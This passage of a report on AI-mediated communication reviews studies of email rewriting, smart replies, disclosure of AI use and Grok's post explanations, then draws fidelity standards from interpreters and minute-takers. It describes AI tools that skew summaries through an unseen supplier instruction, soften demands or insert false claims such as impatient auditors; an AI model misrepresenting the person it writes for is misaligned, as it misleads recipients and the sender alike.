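### One line in the instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a tool for readers, X's "Explain this post" button, which has the company's Grok model give background on a post. Using the instructions that X has published for this feature, they had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok gave three claims per post, and they repeated the process five times, producing 1,170 claims.

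For posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the writer's position and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half backed the writer's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance depended mainly on the guideline to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, they could no longer detect a significant bias.

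The posts were from 2016 and covered a single topic, and Grok added context instead of rewriting them. But the result shows that a supplier can change which side a tool favours with one sentence that users may never read. An employer that tells its summarising tool to "focus on solutions" might similarly get summaries with fewer objections.

### From a social network to a firm

The feedback should be more limited in a firm than on a social network. Many office questions are settled after two or three emails, and in the example above, opinion had moved by only 0.035 after the first round, less than the edit itself. Colleagues also talk in person, where no tool edits what they say. Events can correct their opinions too, since everyone will find out if the regional offices miss the new deadline.

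Tsirtsis and colleagues measured biases on politics and religion. Models may have picked up a leaning on gun control from their training, but there is no particular reason to expect one on when an office in Leeds should get its figures. They seem more likely to have a general tendency to make proposals sound more welcome than they are, though the study didn't test for that.

Other differences make a firm more vulnerable. If an employer gives everyone the same tool, its errors won't cancel out as they might among people who use different ones. Influence is also less equal in a firm. The formula for amplification assumes that each person exerts as much influence as they receive, but Priya can decide the matter alone. If her summary overstates the support for the deadline, that is enough to distort her decision, even without feedback.

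The simulation also keeps the same people connected throughout. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI mediation can change who talks to whom and bring people with different opinions into contact. This could be a benefit on a social network, but Dana has less choice about whom she talks to, since she needs the March figures from Markus whatever she thinks of his emails.

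## How does AI mediation affect recipients' behaviour and trust?

Suppose Dana sends Markus the cheerful version of her note, and he sends the figures a day late. The friendly wording may have made the deadline sound flexible. Or Markus may have noticed that "I hope you're having a good week!" didn't sound like her, guessed that a chatbot wrote it, and decided he needn't put in more effort than she had. Or his email program may have labelled the message as AI-assisted.

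Wording, suspicion of AI use and disclosure of AI use affect recipients separately, sometimes in opposite directions. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by showing readers different texts without mentioning AI, and the effect of disclosure by showing everyone the same text and changing only what they tell readers about who wrote it. Suspicion is harder to study because readers form it for themselves, and someone who already dislikes a sender may be quicker to suspect her of using AI.

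### Playful and professional emails at six companies

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026), in *Playful AI in Professional Email*, tested the effect of wording in real office emails. According to Harel (2026), in *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט*, an interview in the Israeli magazine *TheMarker*, Lazebnik had been sending some of his work emails in a theatrical or medieval style. He thought he was getting warmer and quicker replies, and wondered whether this was just his own experience.

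The experiment involved 121 employees of six companies in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine. Over three weeks, each employee wrote some emails unaided and had GPT-5 rewrite others, some in a playful tone and some in a professional one. The order of the three conditions varied at random. GPT-5 had to keep the facts, names, dates and requests, but the playful versions could be quite silly. A pirate email might open with "Ahoy", and a medieval one might say "when the sun rises" instead of "tomorrow morning".

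Across 16,880 emails, playful rewriting raised the positivity score by 0.068 and professional rewriting lowered it by 0.041. Neither significantly changed how many emails recipients opened, how many they answered or how long they took to reply. The result for professional rewriting is mildly reassuring for Dana. But the researchers didn't measure what people did after replying, so a quick reply from Markus wouldn't show that he would meet the deadline.

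Ben-Zion and Lazebnik nevertheless conclude that AI editing affected recipients' behaviour indirectly, because it changed the emails' emotional tone and more positive emails got more attention. Harel reports that recipients opened about 50% of the most negative emails and answered 14%, while they opened 67% of the most positive and answered 33%. When the researchers compared emails from the same sender, a one-point rise in positivity multiplied the odds of opening by 2.05 and the odds of a reply by 3.32.

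The experiment randomised the rewriting, which supports the claim that rewriting makes emails more positive. It didn't randomise positivity, so the link between positivity and replies is only a correlation. Comparing emails from the same sender rules out the explanation that cheerful people get more replies, but not differences between one sender's emails. For example, someone might write warmly to thank a friend who would have replied anyway, and coldly when chasing, for the third time, a colleague who rarely answers email.

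The open rates make this explanation more likely. People usually decide whether to open an email before reading it, so its tone could hardly have influenced that decision, except through the subject line or preview. Recipients were probably more willing to open the positive emails for some other reason, such as how well they knew the sender or what the email was about, and that could also have made them more willing to reply.

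Even if positivity caused all of the extra replies, the effect of the rewriting would be small. A rise of 0.068 would multiply the odds of a reply by 3.32^0.068, or about 1.085. This would raise an email's chance of a reply from 25% to about 26.6%. Professional rewriting would lower it to about 24%. The experiment could easily have missed differences this small, so its lack of a direct effect doesn't disprove the indirect one. But the experiment doesn't support the statement in Harel's article that reply rates plunge when people ask AI to sound professional.

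### What readers infer when nobody mentions AI

AI mediation can change a recipient's opinion of the sender even when it doesn't change how quickly they reply. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured such opinions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from each writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writers could edit the result. About 10,000 other people read both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which.

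When writers used AI, readers rated them 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry, and rated their political opinions 4.5 points more extreme. Readers were also much more likely to take them for well-educated native speakers of English. These changes were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph, as it would with Dana's note.

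A further 8,798 readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, and found their text more persuasive, when the AI had distorted readers' impressions more. This suggests that recipients may not penalise distortion. If a tool makes Dana's guess about the regional offices sound like knowledge, Markus may trust her more, at least until the guess turns out to be wrong.

Some of these changes could help people whom readers underestimate. Writers whose own words had made them seem least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than three. If Markus's colleagues in Leeds take his opinions less seriously because of his English, a tool could reduce that disadvantage. But the readers were judging strangers who wrote about politics, and people who have worked with Markus for years know more about him than they could learn from one paragraph.

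Senders may also need different wording to be liked than to get what they want. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, studied assistants that recommended a more positive or more negative tone in online negotiations. They then asked 408 people to rate original and revised messages. The revisions changed how recipients saw the sender and how willing they said they were to make concessions. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that positive emotion makes a negotiator more likeable, whereas anger can win larger concessions. So a tool that makes Dana sound more pleasant might improve her relationship with Markus but weaken her case for getting the figures on Thursday.

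Researchers should also not assume that people who like a message trust its sender. In Edelman and Ngwe's *Sound Like Me*, people compared human-written messages with rewrites by a Microsoft Copilot feature that imitates a user's sent emails, and said they would rather receive the rewrites. But people may enjoy reading a clear message without finding it more believable.

### Suggested replies and suspected replies

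The smart-reply experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues predate most of this research but remain unusually useful because they measured both what partners did and what people thought their partners had done. In one experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether each person would see replies suggested by Google's software. Participants could not tell whether their partner had suggested replies available, or whether a particular message was one. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent.

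People rated partners who used more suggested replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. To establish this, the researchers used an instrumental-variable estimate, which relies only on randomised access to the suggestions. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't have been enough, since people who often use suggested replies may be more agreeable anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with access to suggested replies use them for 15% of their messages and receive ratings three points higher than people without access. If access can affect ratings only by leading people to use the suggestions, that 15% must have produced the three points. At that rate, going from sending no suggested replies to sending only suggested replies would add 3 / 0.15 = 20 points.

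The estimated gains were 15.7 points for cooperation and 21.8 for closeness. They look large because they describe a change from using no suggestions to using only suggestions, which hardly anyone made. The researchers also excluded six pairs who had mostly just clicked suggestions. At the average rate of use, the estimates correspond to gains of about two points for cooperation and three for closeness. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

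Suspected use was linked to the opposite result. After the conversation, the researchers explained smart replies and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them. The more use people suspected, the less cooperative and more domineering they found their partner, and the less close they felt to them, even after the researchers took the partner's actual use into account.

People weren't good at guessing whether their partners had used AI. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Many people must have suspected partners who had typed nearly everything themselves. Suspicion may have lowered their ratings of their partners, or a poor impression of their partners may have made them suspicious. For example, if Markus feels slighted by replies from Dana that he finds curt and impersonal, he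 might then decide that software wrote them.

The evidence is mixed on whether the better ratings came from the cheerfulness of Google's suggestions. In the first experiment, people wrote somewhat more positive messages when their partner used more suggested replies. In a second, 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, deliberately positive ones, deliberately negative ones or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did, but Google's didn't make them significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The small differences between conditions almost disappeared when the researchers left the suggested replies out of the analysis.

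These were brief chats between strangers, and the suggestions were much simpler than those a current language model would write. They still show that a tool can improve the impression its user makes, but that people who suspect someone of using it think less of that person.

### How often do recipients suspect AI?

Suspicion that AI wrote a message matters less if recipients seldom feel it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 American adults an email from "Alex". It was a friend's thank-you message, an application for a nanny or data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written every email, so any difference between groups reading the same email came from what the researchers told them about it.

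Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence, which the researchers combined into one score. The average was 0.39 among people who believed Alex had written every word and -0.94 among those who believed AI had. People who heard nothing about AI gave an average of 0.43, almost the same as those who believed Alex was the writer.

A fourth group learned that the message might have come from either source, and their average was 0.13. Zhu and Molnar estimate how suspicious this group was by treating its score as a weighted average of the two certain cases:

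implied probability of AI = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

The unrounded figure is 19.4%. It may understate people's real suspicion, because someone who thinks Alex probably used AI might still not want to mark him down without proof. But 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, so they were probably too trusting.

Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and a wider range of messages, gave much the same results. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect others of using it.

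Unlike these participants, Markus knows how Dana usually writes, so he might be suspicious of a sudden "Thanks so much!" that a stranger wouldn't notice. But familiarity may also make people complacent. Participants in the first experiment guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for messages, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

A survey suggests that workers who suspect a message was written by AI shouldn't be very sure of it. Resume Now, a company that sells help with job applications, asked 1,006 US workers which of two workplace messages AI had written. According to WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026), 48% chose the wrong one, and 74% of that group were confident in their answer. Random guessing would give about the same error rate, although a single pair of messages can't show how well people would do in general.

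The email company ZeroBounce surveyed 750 employees and 250 managers. Among the managers, 41% had used AI to draft or revise a performance review, and 17% had done so for a layoff email. Among the employees, 26% suspected that they had received an AI-written review, MarketingProfs reports. The managers weren't necessarily these employees' bosses, so the difference between 41% and 26% doesn't measure how many AI-written reviews went undetected.

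The clues employees use to spot AI writing are more worrying. The most common, named by 59%, was language that seemed too formal or robotic. Rewriting tools tend to make emails more formal, but many people also write more formally in a second language. Markus could lose his colleagues' goodwill because they think he used a chatbot, when he was only writing carefully.

### What happens when recipients know

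Cardon and Coman's study of managers' emails examines disclosed AI use, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that employees can detect AI. They surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States, as Dolan (2025) describes in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. Each participant considered an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals, sent either by their supervisor or by themselves. They were told how much AI had contributed to it.

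The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 93% of participants agreed that a supervisor was the author of an email AI had only lightly edited. Only 25% agreed when AI had written most of the email from a short prompt that participants couldn't see. The share who found the supervisor sincere fell from 83% to between 40% and 52%, depending on the version. Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI.

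The study can't support the university article's further claim that employees can often detect AI-generated content, because the researchers told participants how much AI had contributed. The emails seem to have varied along with the amount of AI help, so some of the fall in perceived sincerity could come from the wording. The subject also makes a large difference, since sincerity matters more in congratulations than in a reminder about the March figures. Many participants made this distinction and were happier with AI writing factual updates. Even for congratulations, most said they were comfortable with their supervisor using it.

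An earlier survey of 887 working adults found milder reactions. *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, by Coman and Cardon, reports that professionals generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably whether or not the researchers disclosed their origin.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), kept the text the same and measured perceived trustworthiness directly. Their 547 participants read a work email or social media post in which someone called JT supported remote work. After learning who had written it, they rated JT from 1 to 7 on qualities such as honesty and reliability.

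| What participants learned | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote part of it and used AI to refine it | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In work emails, the difference in trust between JT writing alone and JT getting help was too small to distinguish from chance. Trust fell sharply when AI did everything. But saying that AI did everything also implied that JT hadn't checked an email sent in his own name, which would be a good reason to distrust him even if a human assistant had written it.

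Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.4 out of 7, yet they trusted JT less when they learned that JT had used AI. Sahebi and colleagues call this a paradox because it gives honest senders a reason to keep quiet. Their results suggest that someone like Dana, who writes her own draft and asks a tool to improve it, would lose very little trust by saying so.

Experiments with money at stake are more encouraging still. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,637 people played trust games. One player receives points and chooses how many to send to a second player. These points triple, and the second player decides how many to return. Sending points requires trust because the second player can keep them all. Before each transfer, the second player wrote a message to encourage it, and half of these players had an AI tool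 that suggested words.

AI help made little or no difference to how much trust the messages earned, whether players measured it in points or in words. In the larger of the two experiments, messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but AI help explained only about 1% of the variation. Telling the first player about the AI didn't change the result. Players with AI finished their messages sooner, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

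These players met once and wanted to know whether they would get their money back, so they had little reason to care whether the message was heartfelt. Senders also kept control of what they wrote, which may be why the results resemble those for JT's lightly assisted email. AI-assisted messages with more AI-written words tended to earn fewer points, though few senders used a moderate amount of help.

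Most of these experiments compare telling recipients about AI use with not telling them. A sender who stays silent also risks being found out. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that when people compared open and secret use of AI directly, they viewed open use more favourably. If Markus is likely to learn from a colleague that Dana used AI, she may do better to tell him herself.

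### Why people mind

A common explanation is that the effort of writing shows that the sender cares, which economists call a costly signal. A handwritten apology is more convincing than a text message partly because it takes longer and is harder to fake. AI makes a thoughtful message easy to produce, so once a recipient knows about the AI, the message is weaker evidence of thought.

In their second experiment, Zhu and Molnar asked participants how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. People who learned that AI had written the message rated all three lower. Mental effort and accuracy together statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

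This has the same weakness as the indirect path in the email experiment. The researchers randomised what people learned about AI, but not how much effort they perceived. Someone annoyed by the use of AI might give Alex low marks on every question, and the effort score would then seem to explain the others. It would be more convincing to tell some readers that Alex spent half an hour working on the message with a chatbot, and others that he spent ten seconds.

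Some people see AI use as a sign of effort. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most interviewees thought that consulting AI about a relationship showed that the other person was taking it seriously. One nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few thought it was perfunctory. All the interviewees had used AI for such advice themselves, and a mother asking how to get closer to her daughter is rather different from a manager using AI to generate a thank-you message. But the interviews suggest that people may object less to AI itself than to what they think it replaced.

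Competence seems to matter as well. Reif and colleagues ran experiments using 384 different descriptions of employees. Participants judged employees who got help from AI more harshly than those who got help from another source, whatever the employee's age, gender or job, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. Some respondents to Cardon and Coman's survey similarly thought a manager ought to be able to write a simple email.

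### Who gets the blame?

A sender may sometimes benefit from sharing responsibility with software. Hohenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on conversations that went wrong, in which people trusted the AI more than their partner and gave it some of the blame they would otherwise have given their partner. Purcell and colleagues describe similar research, in which AI helped restore trust after a failed interaction by acting as a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

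This can protect Dana only if Markus knows she used a tool. If the professional version of her note offends him and he thinks she wrote every word, he will blame her alone. Even if he knows, he may reasonably point out that she read the text and pressed send. She would have a better excuse if the offensive wording came from a tool's translation into German, which she can't read.

A sender who shifts blame to the AI also loses credit to it, as the supervisors' congratulations show. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a possible reason for both. In its experiments, which used apologies and accusations, people thought a message labelled as AI-assisted was less informative about the sender's moral character. On this account, the label makes an apology weaker evidence that Dana is kind and an accusation weaker evidence that she is cold. Disclosing AI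 help might therefore do her some good when she has been harsh, even though it spoils a thank-you.

### Does a polished objection count as speaking up?

Suppose Tom, whose objection was left out of the meeting notes, asks a chatbot to help him write a tactful email to Priya about the earlier deadline. According to The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026), organisational psychologists use "employee voice" to mean a willingness to speak up when silence would be safer. The article raises the question of whether a message that took ninety seconds to polish still counts as employee voice.

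The studies in the article don't answer this question, because none of them, as described, involved a manager receiving an objection that AI had polished. A survey of 203 service employees linked greater awareness of AI to fewer suggestions and safety warnings, because the employees felt insecure about their jobs. Another survey, of 319 hotel employees in China, linked it to more of both among people who had their managers' support and wanted to learn. A 2026 study by Shiqi Wang and colleagues found that employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns, but not emotional ones, with an algorithmic manager than with a human one. The evidence for the headline's claim that AI can silence employees is mostly about their fear of losing their jobs, which has little to do with writing tools.

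By the psychologists' definition, Tom's email should count. He risks annoying Priya by sending it under his own name, and having a chatbot help with the wording doesn't reduce that risk much. Chatbots may even help people speak up who would otherwise stay silent for fear of sounding rude or writing badly. But the chatbot could make the objection so mild that Priya doesn't recognise it as one. Software similarly failed to recognise hostile comments after they had been polished.

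Tom's manager might also think he cares less because he had help. The closest evidence is JT's work email, because it argued for an opinion, in this case support for remote work. Readers found the AI-assisted version almost as authentic as the unaided one and were about as likely to use its contents in forming their own view. But support for remote work is popular, and JT wasn't contradicting his boss. Managers may be more eager to find a reason to dismiss Tom's email than strangers were to dismiss JT's.

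Managers' willingness to listen may matter more than who chose the words. In a study of 500 US workers cited in the same article, Enzhu Dong and colleagues found that organisational listening, rather than better AI, encouraged employees to speak up. If Priya ignored Tom on the call, a better email may not be enough.

### Trust between people who keep working together

Most of these experiments study a single message from a stranger or an imagined colleague. The main exception is the email experiment, which followed real senders for three weeks, but it tracked opens and replies, not whether colleagues' trust in each other changed. Zhu and Molnar's two experiments were seven months apart and had different participants, so they show how suspicion changed in the population, not within a relationship.

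Sahebi and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Nkembuh (2025). In remote professional collaboration, AI mediation reduced trust at first, but disclosing it improved understanding between cultures and satisfaction with negotiations, and relationships grew stronger. If this is right, an experiment that stops after the first message could overstate the harm of disclosure.

Repeated use could also make things worse. Some of Cardon and Coman's respondents feared that teams would lose their sense of connection if AI wrote everything. Lazebnik told Harel that the only person sending perfect English emails would probably benefit, but that people get used to them once everybody sends them. Markus might enjoy Dana's first warm email, but by the fiftieth he could have trouble believing her when she really is grateful.

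## What would it mean for a tool to be faithful to the sender's intent?

Suppose Dana is angry when she writes her note to Markus, and she then asks a tool to make her sound calm. If the tool does this well, Markus won't be able to tell she was angry. People could reasonably call that a success or a failure, depending on what they think the tool should be faithful to.

### Four possible standards

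The simplest standard is that the tool should keep the draft's tone. We know Dana wrote the draft, while anything else about her intentions is partly guesswork, and anyone can check the result by comparing the two texts. This standard suits someone who only wants proofreading, but Dana has just said she doesn't want to sound like her draft. People have long written angry letters and then decided not to send them. Holding Dana to her draft would treat her first attempt as a better guide to her intent than her second thoughts.

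A tool could instead convey the attitude Dana wants to show. She has to go on working with Markus, so she should decide how she comes across, as she would if she rewrote the note herself. By this standard, a calm message from an angry sender can be entirely faithful. But it is hard to find out what she wants, since "calm" could mean anything from civil to unconcerned.

The tool could instead try to achieve Dana's purpose. She wants the March figures by noon on Thursday, so wording that gets them is more useful to her than wording that reproduces her mood. Skopos theory, described earlier, judges translations in much the same way. But a lie might serve her purpose just as well. A tool designed only to get the figures could add that the auditors are asking for them, or that Dana will be in trouble with Priya, and she might be horrified to find either claim in her email.

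The remaining standard is based on what Markus needs to know. He has to decide how worried to be and whether to apologise, and he can do this sensibly only if he judges Dana accurately, so a tool that hides her anger does him some harm. But this standard would entitle him to know about feelings that Dana may properly keep to herself. Nobody thinks she deceives him if she takes a moment to calm down before typing.

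### What Dana means and what she gives away

In his 1957 article "Meaning", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on her audience, such as producing a belief, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises her intention. If Dana writes "This is the third time" so that Markus will realise she wants him to know she is annoyed, the annoyance is part of what she means. But she might be trying to write a neutral reminder and fail to keep the annoyance out. Then it is a symptom, like a shaking voice, and Markus has detected something she wasn't telling him.

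The two notes could be identical, so a tool can't always distinguish them from the draft alone. Her request helps, because if she asks to sound calm, she doesn't want her anger to be part of the message, and removing it doesn't misrepresent what she means. The rough version of Grice's account is good enough for office email, although philosophers have found awkward cases for it, such as a student in an oral exam who means what she says without expecting to convince the examiner of anything new.

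A calm message can still be a demand. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering or warning (an illocutionary act), from what she brings about by saying it, such as alarming someone (a perlocutionary act). John Searle later classed orders, requests and suggestions as directives, attempts to get the hearer to do something, and noted that some are much stronger than others. Dana's original note was an order, while the cheerful version may only express a hope.

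People often make requests indirectly, so the polite wording isn't necessarily to blame. Searle's work on indirect speech acts explains why someone who answers "Could you pass the salt?" with "Yes" and carries on eating has misunderstood. A more useful check is to compare what doing nothing would mean for Markus after each version. He would be ignoring an instruction if he had received Dana's original note, but only disappointing a colleague if he had received the cheerful one.

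Austin's distinction also shows why it's a mistake to judge a tool's fidelity by whether Markus sends the figures. Sending them is an effect of the message, and it depends on whether he has them and whether he's at work that day. He might not send them even if the tool conveyed Dana's demand perfectly, and he might send them quickly if the tool falsely added that an auditor was impatient for them.

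The most defensible standard seems to be that the recipient should take from the delivered message what the sender meant to convey, including her attitude and whether she was demanding, asking or suggesting. Her draft, her request and her purpose are all evidence of what she meant. Markus's interest in judging her accurately matters too, but mostly as a question of honesty. If Dana asked a tool to present her guess about the regional offices as a certainty, a tool that followed that instruction would be faithful to her, but she would be misleading Markus, and a good tool might refuse for that reason.

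### How interpreters, minute-takers and editors handle it

Some professions have long relayed other people's words, and their rules differ a good deal. Court interpreters have the strictest. The Indiana courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) forbids them to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" what anyone says, and requires them to keep crude language crude. They must convey the speaker's tone and emotions without acting them out, and must not supply what they think a witness meant. The code rejects word-for-word translation where it would distort the meaning.

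Toastmasters' *Cultural Nuances* describes an interpreter who broke this kind of rule. After a witness insulted the defendant for several minutes, she told the court only that the witness disagreed with what the defendant had said. The judge warned her to use the same type of language as the witness. Her version was true, and many summarising tools would produce something like it.

The Delaware courts say interpreters must ensure that the English record shows precisely what a person said, and must put people who don't speak English on an equal footing with those who do. The court doesn't help an English-speaking witness sound reasonable, so an interpreter shouldn't do that for a Spanish-speaking one.

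Medical interpreters in the United States have more room for judgement. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code*, from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, asks them to consider the likely outcome of each decision instead of following rigid rules. But they still have to pass on rude remarks and keep the speaker's level of politeness. In one scenario in NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, a surgeon is very brusque. The interpreter conveys this, then asks the patient whether to request more politeness. The patient says no, because they care about the surgeon's skill. If the interpreter had quietly softened the surgeon's words, the patient would not have had that choice.

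The same guidance defines communicative intent as what a speaker aims to achieve through an utterance. Under it, interpreters should not manipulate a message to influence someone's decision. They can use the speaker's purpose to understand her words, but not as a reason to replace those words with more effective ones.

Conference interpreters make a similar promise. *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*, a page from their international association, AIIC, says human interpreters can help convey a speaker's intended tone, including emotion and humour. The page promotes human interpreters over AI, so it is better evidence of what the profession thinks clients value than of how well interpreters convey tone.

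Minute-takers do almost the opposite. According to ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), guidance from the British body for company secretaries, minutes should record what a board did, not what people said. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia's *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025) recommends "non-emotive and impartial language" for significant issues that directors raise. Under this guidance, a minute-taker should leave out that Dana was tired of chasing people.

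Minute-takers still have to pay attention to tone. ICSA lists capturing people's tone as well as their arguments among the skills they need. They have to notice that Markus's "I suppose we could try it" was reluctant before deciding whether "the team agreed" is a fair record. The Australian statement warns that AI transcription can't recognise tone, intent or non-verbal cues. That may be too sweeping for current tools, but a transcript alone loses the awkward silence after Tom spoke.

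### Why an interpreter keeps the insult

The professions differ mainly because their readers need different things. A jury has to decide whether to believe a witness, so the way he talks about the defendant is relevant. Minutes tell people what a board decided and why. Directors share responsibility for the decision, so it rarely matters which of them got angry during the discussion.

Naming speakers in minutes can misrepresent them. The Australian statement points out that directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold so that the board examines a proposal properly. If the minutes attributed that view to a director, a later reader would get the director's position wrong, and the director might not volunteer to play devil's advocate again.

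It also matters who can correct the text. A witness who needs an interpreter usually can't check the English version, but directors see draft minutes and can ask for changes, so it is safer for a minute-taker to leave things out. Directors can also insist that some things stay in. Both sets of guidance allow for recording dissent, and ICSA suggests naming a director who asks for it.

Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, falls between a transcript and minutes. Its editors remove repetitions and correct obvious mistakes but should leave out nothing that adds to a speech's meaning. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes how the MP Andrew Faulds apologised in 1978 for calling another member a "fat-arsed twit". He said he couldn't expunge the words, and they are still in the record. In 1966, the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out some of his own words that might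 have seemed a slur on farmers. The reporters accepted the change, but the Speaker had the passage restored.

The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* lets reporters lightly edit speeches but requires a more strictly verbatim report when the subject is politically sensitive. It also says that reporters should mostly keep committee witnesses' exact words. The same principle would suit office software. A note-taking tool can tidy a discussion about the Christmas party, but it should stay much closer to people's words in a meeting about who made the accounts late.

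Copyeditors can change more of the wording, because they can go back to the writer. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards* tells them to work towards a consistent voice, tone and register without altering the intended meaning. Guidance from CIEP (2024), the British editors' institute, tells copyeditors to make small, uncontroversial corrections themselves and ask the author about anything ambiguous. The University of Edinburgh's *Guide to copy editing* (2022) advises staff to keep the writer's voice where possible. If a piece needs a complete rewrite, they should ask their manager whether to rewrite it themselves or return it to the writer.

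A rewriting tool works much like a copyeditor, but it typically rewrites the whole text without checking anything with the writer. Translation tools should follow the interpreters' rules, since the sender often can't read the result, and the translation briefs described earlier are also a useful model. Note-taking tools can follow the practice of minute-takers, provided that attendees can correct the notes. The summary that Markus's email program puts above Dana's message has no close equivalent. It is a bit like having an assistant who reads the post and reports it in her own words, without the letter writers knowing that she exists.

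### Whom does the tool serve?

These professions have also had to decide whom they work for. An interpreter in an Indiana court serves the court, even if one of the parties is paying. ICSA says that a company secretary acts for the company, not for individual directors, and should resist pressure to make the minutes inaccurate. NCIHC expects interpreters to tell everyone present who employs them when they are hired by a workers' compensation insurer, which may have an interest in the patient's answers. With office software, this is seldom as clear. Dana's rewriting tool appears to work for her, but her employer may have chosen it and written instructions that she has never seen.

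Until Dana presses send, she can change her mind as often as she likes. After that, her employer may return a message that breaks its rules, such as a ban on abuse. But it shouldn't have software soften her email and deliver it under her name without telling her, because Markus would mistake the company's attitude for hers. This doesn't apply to an announcement in the company's own name, because the company is then the sender.

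Dana has less control over her words once other people have heard or read them. She can object if the meeting notes misreport her, but she can't have the notes changed to improve on what she said. ICSA applies this rule to directors, who may correct the draft minutes at the next meeting but may not use the correction to add dissent they never expressed.

The recipient's summary is the hardest case. Markus chose the tool, he has a full inbox, and nobody could stop him from reading only the first line of Dana's email. He is entitled to a summary that omits things, even his colleagues' bad temper. But if the summary states that Dana blames the regional handover, it makes a claim about her, and she has a legitimate interest in that claim being true. Markus's right to decide how much he learns about her views doesn't justify misrepresenting them.

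Dana's and Markus's interests usually coincide, because Markus will suffer too if his summary hides an urgent deadline. They conflict when a tool reveals more to him than Dana intended. For example, she may work hard to write a calm message, and his email program may add "Sender appears frustrated". The label might be correct and useful to him, but it is a guess about something she chose not to say. By convention, interpreters make it clear when they are speaking for themselves, for instance by starting with "The interpreter suspects". Software could similarly separate its guesses about mood from its account of what the sender wrote.

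Employers may want something different, such as meeting notes that make the team look united. Loughborough University's *Committee Minutes Overview* says that minutes should include major contrary views, but that a member who wants a particular view noted normally needs the chair's approval. In a small meeting like Dana's, the chair would be Priya, who proposed the plan Tom objected to. A note-taking tool with the same rule would let her decide whether his objection appeared.

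### A specification

A supplier or an employer could turn all this into a fairly short set of rules for a rewriting tool.

| Rule | What it covers | In Dana's note |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, unless the sender asks for that particular change | Position, strength, urgency, and who said or must do what | Markus has to fix the delay. The figures are late for the third time and due by noon on Thursday. Dana only suspects the handover. |
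| Change by default | Spelling and grammar, where the correction is obvious | Nothing, because the note has no mistakes |
| Change only with permission | Warmth, formality, and hedges that only make a message politer | Adding good wishes, replacing "sort it out" with "resolve", or inserting "possibly" |

A general request can permit the changes in the last row. "Make this more professional" clearly allows a more formal verb. It less clearly allows "Thanks so much!", and it never allows the tool to turn a demand into a hope. For that, Dana would have to say something like "make it clear that he doesn't have to do this". She can change anything she likes, but she has to be more specific about the things that Markus will act on.

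Hedges can belong in more than one row. As with summaries, a tool must keep the ones that express real doubt, but if Dana wanted to sound firmer, it could drop an "I think" that is only there for politeness. When it can't tell which kind a hedge is, it should leave the wording unchanged or ask the sender.

Correcting grammar can also change a message's tone. "No." isn't a full sentence, but a tool that expanded it into one would weaken a refusal. Repeated exclamation marks can be a sign of anger, so a tool should treat them as part of the tone, not as punctuation errors. Even a plain correction to Markus's English can make him seem more fluent than he is. Most people who write in a second language would probably welcome that, but they should be able to turn the corrections off.

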